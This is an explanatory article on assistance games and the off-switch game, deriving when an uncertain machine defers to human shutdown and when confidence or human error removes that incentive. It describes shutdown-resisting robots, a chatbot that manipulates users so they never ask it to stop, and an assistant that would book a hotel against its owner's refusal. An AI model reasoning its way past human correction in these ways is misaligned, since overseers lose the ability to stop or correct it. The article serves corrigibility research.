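# How deference in assistance games depends on the machine's prior over human objectives

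## What is an assistance game, and what does it mean for a machine to defer?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that work towards the same end, where only the person knows what that end is. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley gave the model its present form in 2016. Others have since used it to study when a machine that always picks the action with the best expected result would let a person overrule it or turn it off. The answer depends largely on what the machine assumes people want before it has seen anyone act.

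The question of deference arises because a machine with one fixed objective can have a reason to resist being turned off. Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot whose only goal is to play chess would resist shutdown unless special precautions were taken. Nobody has to program a survival instinct into it, because a robot that is off wins no more games, and so any action that leads to shutdown scores very badly against its goal. Staying on is an instrumental goal, one that serves almost any other goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* retells Stuart Russell's version, in which a robot sent for coffee has the same reason to stay on, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell co-authored several of the papers discussed below.

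Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made the point for almost any objective, and added that explaining the mistake to the machine does not help. A machine that maximises U still evaluates a proposed correction by U, and so rates it as bad, even after learning that its programmers meant it to maximise something else. The remedy they examined most closely adjusts the utility of shutdown until the machine is indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button, though they did not claim that this fully solves the problem.

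In an assistance game, the machine is designed to have the same objective as the person, but it starts out uncertain what that objective is.

### Some vocabulary and a pile of newspapers

Suppose a household robot finds a stack of newspapers in the hall and could take them out for recycling. A *reward function* gives each thing that can happen a number for how good it is for someone. *Utility* measures how good a whole outcome is, and in a one-off decision the two are the same. Say that recycling the papers is worth +5 to the owner if they are rubbish and −15 if she has been keeping them for a reason, and that leaving them is worth 0.

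The robot's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to her possible objectives before it has any evidence, say 80% that the papers are rubbish and 20% that she wants them. The *expected utility* of recycling them is the sum of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, which is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = +1. If the only choice is between recycling the papers and leaving them, a machine that maximises expected utility recycles them.

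Suppose the owner now takes a paper from the pile and sits down to read it, and that someone who wants the papers is four times as likely to do this as someone who doesn't. The odds were four to one that the owner didn't want the papers, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes them even. The revised probabilities are the robot's *posterior*. With these probabilities, recycling is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 15 = −5, so the robot leaves the pile alone.

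The *support* of the prior is the set of objectives to which it gives more than zero probability. Here there are two. If the owner instead wants the papers to go to a neighbour, the robot will never learn this by watching her, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and a probability of zero stays zero.

### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game of the same name, usually shortened to CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. The paper identifies two problems with using this method to align a machine. A robot that watches a person make coffee and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for her. And a person who makes coffee efficiently,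 as if nobody were watching, teaches the robot poorly.

Their game has these parts:

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the human, and a separate set for the machine;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the two actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, each encoding one thing the human might want, and a reward function R(s, h, m; θ) of the state, the human's action and the machine's action;
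- an initial distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human ever sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice, and receive the same reward. The machine can base its behaviour on past states and actions.

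A toy game from the same paper shows how information passes between the players. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Under the prior, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose the robot expects the human to make two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If it sees her make two staples, it estimates θ as 1/6, the average of the remaining range. It then makes 90 staples, because it expects them to be worth 75 to her, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

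The human has good reason to account for this when she acts. If her θ is 0.49, two staples are worth slightly more to her than one of each (1.02 against 1). But making two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while the mixed batch would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Her action communicates what she wants, and what the robot infers from it depends on its prior and on its *human model*, its assumption about how a person's choices depend on what the person wants.

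The idea of a helper that does not know the goal is older than CIRL. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced hidden-goal Markov decision processes, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed them further in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person picks a goal from a finite list, such as the dishes she might cook, and the assistant sees her actions but not her goal. The model treats her behavior as a fixed part of the environment, so she cannot adapt it to teach the assistant, whereas in CIRL she is a player and can.

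### The assumption inside P₀

In the definition, P₀ is the distribution from which the human's objective is drawn, and because both players know it, it is also the machine's prior. The robot may be wrong about whether a particular owner wants her old newspapers, but it knows how common such owners are. If one in five owners keeps old papers for a reason, the robot's prior probability that this owner does is exactly 20%. This is a legitimate way to set up a game, but any theorem about the game as defined assumes a correct prior, and the definition doesn't explain where a real machine would get one.

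Fern and colleagues were more open about the difficulty. They expected that designers would often lack an accurate goal distribution and an accurate description of how the person behaves, and they proposed estimating both from experience. But their assistant is given the list of possible goals, so the method still assumes that the distribution has the correct support.

Most later work keeps the assumption in some form. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, state that both players know P₀ and present this as the convention of the field. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, in a setting with more than 10^400 possible goals. They tested generalisation on houses the assistant had not seen, but these came from the same collection as the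 training houses. An exception is the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Its definition includes no shared prior, and the human's preferences can change from round to round. However, the assistant sees the reward after every round, which gives it much more information than the CIRL robot has.

The machines in the theory are idealised agents that hold explicit probabilities over human objectives and maximise expected utility. Developers do not build current language models this way. The dominant method, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, trains a model to give responses that human raters prefer, and does not encourage the model to stay uncertain about what the user wants.

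### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced the assistance game to a single round to isolate the question of shutdown. The machine is considering one action, which has value U to the human, while shutdown has value zero. The human knows U and chooses accordingly. The machine has only a probability distribution over U, and they again assume that U is actually drawn from that distribution.

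The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Machine's move | Human chooses "off" | Human chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
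| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

The human's choice matters only in the last row. For the household robot, U is either +5 or −15, and the robot can carry the papers out, shut down, or hold up the pile and ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is never worse than the other options if the human decides rationally.

The table relies on three assumptions that favor asking. Asking takes none of the human's time and causes no annoyance, shutdown is worth zero whether the human or the machine causes it, and the human's decision is the machine's only source of further information about U. The paper notes that with other sources available, a machine might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can, and only then decide whether to act.

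### Deference, obedience and corrigibility

Here, a machine *defers* when it proposes an action and then abides by the human's decision, including a decision to switch the machine off. A machine in the off-switch game defers because deferring has the highest expected utility, so different probabilities or payoffs could make it stop deferring.

*Obedience* means following orders, for whatever reason. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, define it as the probability that a robot does what the human has just ordered. A blindly obedient robot scores 1, and they doubt that anyone should want that in the long run. A self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child turn on manual mode by accident. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a stricter definition that covers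 only shutdown, under which an obedient machine is certain to shut down whenever the human requests it. The deferring move consists only of asking before acting, which neither definition requires.

*Corrigibility* is much broader than deference. Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible machine as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the machine tends to repair it or at least report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

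A machine can be obedient and still fail this test badly. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, in which case it never disobeys. Or a machine might make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do serious harm, so a sensible user would keep it running. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and likewise requires that the machine neither block the shutdown mechanism nor force its activation.

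The off-switch game does not include moves for any of this. For example, the newspaper robot cannot hide the interesting issues at the bottom of the pile before it asks. A proof that a machine defers in the game therefore covers only one component of corrigibility, under the game's assumptions. Carey and Everitt say that CIRL meets all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in some toy problems, but that its machines may ignore instructions when the human is less rational or the prior is inaccurate.

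### What the machine can have wrong

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the machine's model and the truth. The mismatch can be in the prior, the reward features, the model of the human or the set of actions.

A prior can include the true objective but assign the wrong probabilities. For example, a manufacturer that surveys only tidy households might ship a robot that is 99% sure old newspapers are rubbish. A prior can also exclude the true objective entirely, as in the example of the neighbour's stove.

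A machine can describe what people care about only in terms of its reward features. Milli and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of these features, with θ as the weights. If the robot's features cover floor space and fire risk but nothing to do with family history, no choice of weights will express why the owner minds losing a particular obituary. In an example that Soares and colleagues called overly simplistic, a machine is told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is uncertain about what produces it. The machine will investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and they would expect it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether satisfaction is the right objective, because its programmers mistakenly specified that objective.

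The simplest model of the human is a rational person, who always picks the best option for herself. A common alternative is a *noisily rational* person, who errs at random, but less often when more is at stake. Researchers must also decide whether the machine should treat a person's actions as deliberate signals or as the actions of someone working alone. In a block-building example, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider a robot that gives more than two-thirds probability to the wrong one of two target shapes. Nothing the human does will stop the robot from building the wrong shape if it assumes she is working alone, but she can correct it from the same starting belief if it treats her placement of a block as a signal.

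An assistance game can include too few actions for either the person or the machine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out odd human moves, such as putting a block far from the others, because a person would very rarely make them under any of the goals considered. Soares and colleagues warned that more capable machines would gain options their programmers had never considered. Carey and Everitt allow for one such option, that a machine may have created other systems that keep running after it stops, by separating the machine's decision to obey from shutdown itself.

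## Why can uncertainty about human goals make a machine accept being switched off?

When the newspaper robot asks before it recycles the pile, it gives up control over what happens but benefits from the owner's knowledge of what the papers are worth to her, which the robot lacks. If she always chooses what is best for her, the papers go out when they are rubbish and stay when she wants them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated this idea as a theorem about the off-switch game and proved it in a few lines of algebra.

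### The proof

The first step is to split the machine's probability distribution over U, the value of the proposed action to the human, at zero. The machine's expected gain, G, is the average of max(U, 0), which counts bad outcomes as zero. Its expected loss, L, is the average of max(−U, 0), which counts good outcomes as zero and bad ones as positive amounts. The newspaper robot assigns an 80% chance to U = 5 and a 20% chance to U = −15, so G = 0.8 × 5 = 4 and L = 0.2 × 15 = 3.

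The machine's three moves then have these expected values:

- Acting at once brings the good outcomes and the bad ones, so it is worth G − L. For the robot this is 4 − 3 = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth G. A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and switches the machine off if U is negative. The payoff is therefore U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0), and G is the average of that.

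The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0)

Subtracting the larger of two numbers from G gives the smaller of the two differences. One difference is G − (G − L) = L, and the other is G − 0 = G. So

Δ = min(G, L)

For the newspaper robot, Δ is 3. G and L are averages of quantities that are never negative, so Δ is never negative, and deferring is never worse than acting or shutting down. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, G and L are both above zero, and deferring is strictly better than either alternative. These two results make up Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper.

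Whether Δ equals G or L depends on what the machine would do if it couldn't ask. If G is larger than L, it would act, and asking avoids the expected loss L. If L is larger, it would shut down, and asking gains it G. After the owner sits down to read one of the papers, the robot estimates a 50% chance that she will tell it to go ahead, so G is 2.5 and L is 7.5. It would leave the pile alone if it couldn't ask, but asking is worth 2.5 because she may tell it to go ahead, so deference in this game can lead a machine to do more than it would have done alone.

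The human's advantage can come from knowing facts as well as from knowing her own tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with a person's exact utility function could still choose something she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks a fact that she has. For example, the owner may remember that she left a cheque between two of the papers. The algebra is the same whether the robot is uncertain about her wishes or about the cheque, as long as she knows the resulting U.

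### Booking a hotel

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives the example of a personal assistant called Robbie, who could book an expensive hotel for his owner, Harriet. Robbie doesn't know how she will feel about the hotel and its price, so he treats every net value to her between −40 and +60 as equally likely, which gives an average of +10. If he had to choose between booking and dropping out, he would book, with a 40% chance of making her worse off.

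Now suppose he can explain the plan and wait. There is a 60% chance Harriet will agree, in which case the value lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. If she refuses, the value is 0. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once.

The formula gives the same answer as subtracting 10 from 18. The bad outcomes average −20 and have a probability of 40%, so L is 8. G is 18, and Δ is the smaller of the two, 8.

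Russell also considers a range from −60 to +40. Its average is −10, so without Harriet's help Robbie would abandon the booking. Here G is 8 and L is 18, and Δ is again 8. This time Robbie gains by asking because Harriet might approve a booking he would otherwise abandon.

Robbie could take either of the two options himself, but he still benefits from letting Harriet choose between them. Russell's explanation is that her choice gives Robbie information.

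### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967 within a standard theory of rational choice. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) summarises the theorem as showing that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Torsell traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson.

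Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the theorem formally. An agent has to pick one action f from a fixed list. It can pick now, using its present probabilities, or it can first observe which of several possible results E occurs, update by Bayes' rule, and then pick. If p(E) is the probability of each result, the theorem says that

Σ p(E) × max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

The left side is the expected value of looking first, which is the expected utility of the best action given each result, averaged over the results. The right side is the expected value of the best action now.

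The inequality holds because the agent could ignore the result and take the action that looks best now, which would give an expected value equal to the right side. Choosing the best action after seeing each result does at least as well on average. It does strictly better if some result with nonzero probability would make a different action strictly better.

In the off-switch game, the machine chooses between going ahead and shutting down, and its evidence is the human's answer, which shows whether U is negative. The best action is to go ahead after a yes and shut down after a no, so the expected value of learning the answer is G. If Robbie didn't ask Harriet, he would book the hotel, but a refusal would change his decision. Her answer is therefore worth something to him before he hears it.

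Neth notes that the match with Good's theorem isn't exact. Good's agent can still choose any of its options after seeing the evidence, while a machine that defers is committed to the human's decision. This makes no difference in the original game, because the machine is certain that the human's answer is right and so has no reason to overrule it. But if the machine thinks the answer might be misleading, learning the answer can be worth more than deferring to it. Good's theorem also relies on other assumptions, such as the agent's certainty that it will update by Bayes' rule.

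### Why lightning is different

Uncertainty about the objective does not produce deference by itself. In many standard decision problems, a machine that is unsure of its reward function behaves exactly as if it knew that function to be the average of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that this holds only if the machine cannot learn more about its reward. An off switch controlled by someone who knows U removes that condition, because pressing the switch gives the machine evidence about U.

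A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, provides no such evidence. Suppose nobody reviews Robbie's plans, but a fault in the booking system randomly cancels 40% of the bookings he submits for review. Submitting a booking is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, while booking directly is worth 10, so he should bypass the review. Robbie estimates that Harriet would also cancel 40% of his proposals, but submitting one to her is worth 18. The whole difference of 12 arises because Harriet cancels only the bookings that would make her worse off, while the fault cancels good and bad ones alike.

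The same holds for any probability. If an action goes ahead with a fixed probability q, regardless of U, waiting is worth q × (G − L). This lies between 0 and G − L, so waiting can at best tie with the better of shutting down and acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the indifference that Soares and colleagues' method produces.

A machine built on these lines could guard its switch against lightning and still let its owner press it. But if its designers model her like lightning, as something that stops the machine at a fixed rate unrelated to U, the machine will have no incentive to defer to her, even if it is extremely uncertain about what she wants.

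### When the machine is certain

Suppose now that the machine puts all its probability on a single value of U, which we can call u. Let π be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is u. Deferring is worth πu, and the best alternative depends on whether u is positive or negative:

- If u is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth u. So Δ = πu − u = −(1 − π)u.
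- If u is negative, the best alternative is to shut down, which is worth 0. So Δ = πu.

Neither expression can be above zero. The first is zero only if π is 1, so that the human is certain to approve a good action. The second is zero only if π is 0, so that she is certain to stop a bad one. This is Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper: for a machine that is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational. (The paper's own equation for this step has the two expressions the wrong way round, which would make deferring attractive even when the human errs. The corollary is correct.)

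If the machine is certain of the human's objective, deferring is optimal only in a weak sense. Even with a perfectly rational human, Δ is exactly zero, so the machine is indifferent between deferring and doing what it would have done anyway. A very small chance of human error is enough to make it stop deferring. If the newspaper robot is certain that recycling is worth +5 and thinks that the owner will mistakenly refuse one time in a hundred, then asking is worth 4.95, and it recycles the papers without asking. The robot that is sent for coffee and has no other objective is in the same position, because it has nothing to learn from anyone who tries to turn it off.

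A machine can also be very uncertain about U and still have no incentive to defer. If Robbie thinks that the hotel is worth somewhere between 5 and 60 to Harriet, he is unsure how much she will like it but sure that she will say yes. L is zero, so Δ is zero. Russell correctly states the general result, which is that Robbie prefers to leave the switch to Harriet as long as he isn't completely certain that he is about to do what she would do herself. He has to be uncertain about whether the action is good for her, not just about how good it is.

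### How fast the incentive shrinks

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress, the machine has an incentive to defer even when it is highly confident that its action is good, but that incentive can become tiny. Neth changes the hotel example so that the value lies between −10 and +90, which makes Robbie 90% sure that Harriet wants the booking. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5, compared with 8 in Russell's version.

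Robbie's estimate of the chance that Harriet will refuse has fallen by a factor of four, from 40% to 10%, but the incentive has fallen by a factor of sixteen because the bad outcomes have also become milder. When the range went down to −40, a bad booking left Harriet worse off by 20 on average, and now it leaves her worse off by 5. L is the probability times the average loss, and both have fallen by a factor of four.

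With a Gaussian belief, the familiar bell curve, the fall is much steeper. For a mean μ above zero and a standard deviation σ, the incentive is

Δ = L = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. With the mean fixed at 1, narrowing the belief has this effect:

| Standard deviation | Probability that the action is bad | Δ |
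|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the incentive, Δ, by a factor of about 20. Halving it again cuts Δ by a further factor of more than 2,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the same relationship and found that Δ approaches zero as the standard deviation does, whatever the mean. Δ also falls as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. For example, a machine that is confident an action is bad has little to gain from asking whether to take it.

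The steep fall in the table depends on the shape of the bell curve, which gives extreme values very little probability. Suppose instead that a machine gives a 99.9% chance to U = +1 and a 0.1% chance to U = −100. L is then 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which is higher than in the second row of the table, even though the machine in that row gives its action a 16% chance of being bad. A small chance of a terrible outcome can therefore keep a machine deferring when a much larger chance of a mildly bad one would not. This requires the machine's beliefs to include the terrible outcome and give it a sensible probability, which is hard to arrange in practice. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that current inference methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty he would want in a truly advanced system.

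### How wrong the prior can be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the prior is correct, but their proof of Theorem 1 doesn't depend on this. G and L are averages under the machine's own belief, and the proof works for any belief, accurate or not.

A robot whose manufacturer surveyed only tidy households is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish. It calculates an expected gain from recycling, G, of 4.95 and an expected loss, L, of 0.15. Recycling the papers at once is therefore worth 4.8, while asking first is worth 4.95, so the robot asks. If this owner wants to keep her papers, she says no and they stay. The prior was badly wrong about her but did no harm, because it still made asking look slightly better than acting.

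The robot can defer to its owner even if its prior leaves out what she actually wants. If she means to give the papers to a neighbour, she will still refuse to let the robot recycle them, and the robot will still abide by her refusal. It deferred because it thought she might want the papers for herself. That reason was wrong, but it was enough, because the game ends after a single decision.

If the machine is certain that the human never errs, and asking is free, its prior only has to give some probability to both positive and negative values of U for it to defer. The prior doesn't have to be accurate. As long as the human really is rational, deferring gives her the best available result, whatever the true value of U.

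This tolerance disappears if either condition fails. Russell notes that Harriet's time is valuable, and that the more inconvenient a question is for her, the more uncertain Robbie has to be before asking it. If a question inconveniences the newspaper owner by the equivalent of 0.2, the robot that is 99% sure will recycle her papers without asking, because it expects to gain only 0.15 from her answer. A robot with the correct figure of 80% expects to gain 3, so it will ask. Accuracy also matters if the human can make mistakes, because the machine then has to weigh its own estimate of U against an answer that might be wrong.

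## How confident must a machine be before it stops deferring?

The proof that deferring is never worse than acting assumed that the human always gives the right answer. Real people mishear questions, misjudge their own tastes and sometimes lie. Deferring can therefore lead to a worse outcome, because the human may block a good action or approve a bad one. A machine that allows for these errors will expect to do better by acting without asking if it is sure enough of its own estimate.

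### A human who errs at a fixed rate

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the value of U, so she approves a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. Deferring is then worth (1 − ε)G − εL, because the machine keeps most of its expected gain G but also incurs part of its expected loss L. Acting at once is still worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0.

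If G is larger than L, the machine would act if it couldn't ask, so

Δ = (1 − ε)G − εL − (G − L) = L − ε(G + L)

If L is larger, the machine would switch itself off, so

Δ = (1 − ε)G − εL = G − ε(G + L)

The two cases combine into

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L)

and the machine has an incentive to defer only if

ε < min(G, L) / (G + L)

This limit follows from a short calculation using the definitions of G and L, and is not a published theorem. When ε is zero, the formula for Δ reduces to the earlier result, min(G, L). The limit is at most one half, so no machine gains anything by deferring to someone who answers by tossing a coin.

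For the beliefs in the earlier examples, the limits are:

| Machine's belief | Chance the action is bad | G | L | Limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, 80% sure they are rubbish | 20% | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| Newspapers, 99% sure they are rubbish | 1% | 4.95 | 0.15 | 2.9% |
| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 40% | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 10% | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% chance of +1, 0.1% chance of −100 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.1 | 9.1% |

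There is no single level of confidence at which deference ends. The machine in the last row is 99.9% sure that its action is good, yet it will still defer to someone who gets one answer in twelve wrong. Robbie is only 90% sure about the second hotel, but he stops deferring if Harriet gets one answer in eighty wrong. The limit on the human's error rate is the smaller of G and L divided by G + L, the average amount at stake in gains and losses together. Robbie's limit is low because a bad booking would bother Harriet only a little and a good one would please her a lot, so possible gains make up almost all of the amount at stake.

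### Booking after a refusal

For the second hotel, which comes from Neth, booking at once is worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable Harriet is worth 40.5. If Harriet errs about 1.2% of the time, asking her is no better than booking at once.

Neth lists several ways Harriet's answer could mislead Robbie. Robbie might mishear a yes as a no, which better microphones might fix. But Harriet might also be lying, deceiving herself about what she wants, or answering strategically. Designers could make Robbie treat every answer as correct, but Neth doubts they would deploy such a machine for anything important, because many tasks require an accurate picture of how people behave. His example is the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and often mislead one another.

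Suppose the error rate is 2%, and suppose Robbie asks anyway and Harriet says no. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The hotel is good for her and she refused by mistake, with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.
- The hotel is bad for her and she refused correctly, with probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098.

A refusal therefore has a probability of 0.116 in total. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this one is a mistake is 0.018 / 0.116, or about 16%. Robbie thinks that Harriet is probably right. But a good hotel is worth 45 to her on average and a bad one costs her only 5, so after her refusal the expected value of booking is

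(0.018 × 45 − 0.098 × 5) / 0.116 ≈ +2.8

If he were free to, Robbie would book the hotel against her wishes while believing that her refusal was probably correct.

This is why Robbie doesn't defer. Deferring would commit him to dropping the booking after a refusal, when he would still expect it to be worth 2.8. A refusal has a probability of 0.116, so the commitment lowers his expected value by 0.32, from 40 to 39.68. If he could hear the answer and then decide for himself, he would book either way and expect 40. Neth gives this as an example of learning an answer being worth more than deferring to it.

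The same reasoning works for any belief and any pattern of human error. The machine defers when it thinks the human's answer is reliable enough to change its decision. If it would otherwise act, a refusal must make it expect the action to do harm. If it would otherwise switch off, an approval must make it expect the action to do good.

Neth points out that even if Harriet is more careful, Robbie will stop deferring once he is confident enough, as long as her error rate is above zero. For example, if he thinks the hotel is worth between −1 and 99 to her, L is 0.005 and G is about 49, so he stops deferring if she gives even one wrong answer in 9,000.

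### A human who errs less when more is at stake

A fixed error rate is easy to work with but not very realistic, since people make more mistakes about things that hardly matter to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore analysed a noisily rational human, who approves an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

A larger β means noisier choices. If β is 5, the newspaper owner has about a 27% chance of wrongly stopping the robot from removing rubbish, which would gain her 5 points. She has about a 5% chance of wrongly letting it recycle papers she wants, which would lose her 15 points. When U is zero, she is equally likely to say yes or no.

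Their Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The theorem follows from a standard property of the bell curve. Deferring is worth the average of U × π(U), and for a bell curve this average equals μ times the average of π(U) plus σ² times the average slope of π(U). Subtracting the value of the best alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and zero otherwise, leaves the two terms of the theorem. (The printed proof swaps the cases of positive and negative μ, but the final formula is right.)

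The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to approve an action when it becomes slightly better for her, so the average slope measures how responsive she is to what is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that for a noisily rational human, this average equals the mean of π(U) × (1 − π(U)), divided by β. The product is largest when she is equally likely to approve or reject the action, and close to zero when her answer is predictable. So the incentive to defer is weak if her choices are nearly random or if she is almost certain to give the same answer whatever the machine proposes. The theorem multiplies responsiveness by the variance σ² because her answer is more useful to a machine that is less certain about U.

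C is a correction, in which the human does the opposite of what the machine would have done alone. A correction is a refusal if μ is positive and an approval if μ is negative. The second term, |μ| × Pr(C), is what the machine would expect to lose through corrections if they were independent of U. When μ is zero, this term disappears, and the machine gains by deferring to anyone whose answers are even slightly responsive to U.

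A variant of this human makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person whose judgement of each option contains a random error that follows a bell curve. Suppose that she sees U plus an error with standard deviation s, and approves if the result is positive. With τ = √(σ² + s²), her average responsiveness is φ(μ/τ)/τ and the probability of a correction is Φ(−|μ|/τ), where φ and Φ are the height of the bell curve and the area to its left, as before. For a machine with μ = 1 and σ = 1, the theorem gives:

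| Human's error s | σ² × responsiveness | \|μ\| × probability of correction | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.239 | 0.186 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.240 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.327 | −0.166 |

As her judgement gets noisier, she overrules the machine more often and her corrections carry less information. This machine stops deferring when s reaches about 0.88. If its belief is half as wide, with σ = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.23, and at σ = 0.25 it is 0.06. For confident machines the limit is close to σ²/|μ|, so halving σ cuts it to about a quarter. A person with s = 0.06 is a very good judge, who would mistake an action worth −0.2 for a good one less than once in a thousand times, but the machine with σ = 0.25 would stop deferring to her if her judgement were any noisier.

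Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a flaw. They imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, so σ is small. The toddler's choices have little to do with whether the car is driving well, so responsiveness is low and most corrections would be mistakes. Together these make Δ negative, so the car should keep driving. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the child's limited reasoning.

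If the human is noisily rational, making every value in the problem a thousand times larger while β stays the same almost eliminates her errors, and the machine defers again. If her error rate is fixed, the same change has no effect, because G and L grow together and the limit stays the same. Deference on large decisions therefore depends heavily on which kind of error people make. Carelessness probably declines as the stakes rise, but it is less obvious that lying and self-deception do. Neth discusses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that is confident in the plan and has some doubt about people's answers might carry it out without asking.

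### Mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals

People may also be more prone to one kind of mistake than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the bell curve and the formula for π(U), and set out to describe the machine's decision with five numbers:

- p, the probability that U is zero or more;
- e₊, the average value of U when it is zero or more;
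- e₋, the average value of U when it is negative;
- r₊, the probability that the human decides correctly when U is zero or more;
- r₋, the probability that she decides correctly when U is negative.

They model a person who errs as a perfectly rational person who wants the opposite. This works because, with only two options, choosing wrongly is the same as minimising one's own utility. Chance first picks the value of the action, then whether the machine faces a rational person, who shares its objective, or an "anti-rational" one, who is its opponent. Benavoli and colleagues object that nobody tries to minimise her own utility, and that the machine in this model never learns about preferences. The first objection is fair as psychology but doesn't affect the arithmetic, which needs only the chance of a wrong answer.

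When U is positive, the human approves with probability r₊. When U is negative, she approves only by mistake, with probability 1 − r₋. The options are therefore worth

Acting: p e₊ + (1 − p) e₋

Deferring: p r₊ e₊ + (1 − p)(1 − r₋) e₋

Subtracting the second from the first gives p(1 − r₊)e₊ + (1 − p)r₋e₋. Since p e₊ is G and (1 − p)e₋ is −L, acting beats deferring when

(1 − r₊) G > r₋ L

The left side is the benefit the human would block by mistake, and the right side is the harm she would correctly prevent. Similarly, switching off beats deferring when the harm she would let through, (1 − r₋)L, is greater than the benefit she would allow, r₊G. If both error rates equal ε, these conditions reduce to the limit given earlier. The paper's theorem, as printed, has r₋ where 1 − r₋ belongs, although its proof has the correct expression. The corollary comparing acting with deferring omits the term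 p e₊.

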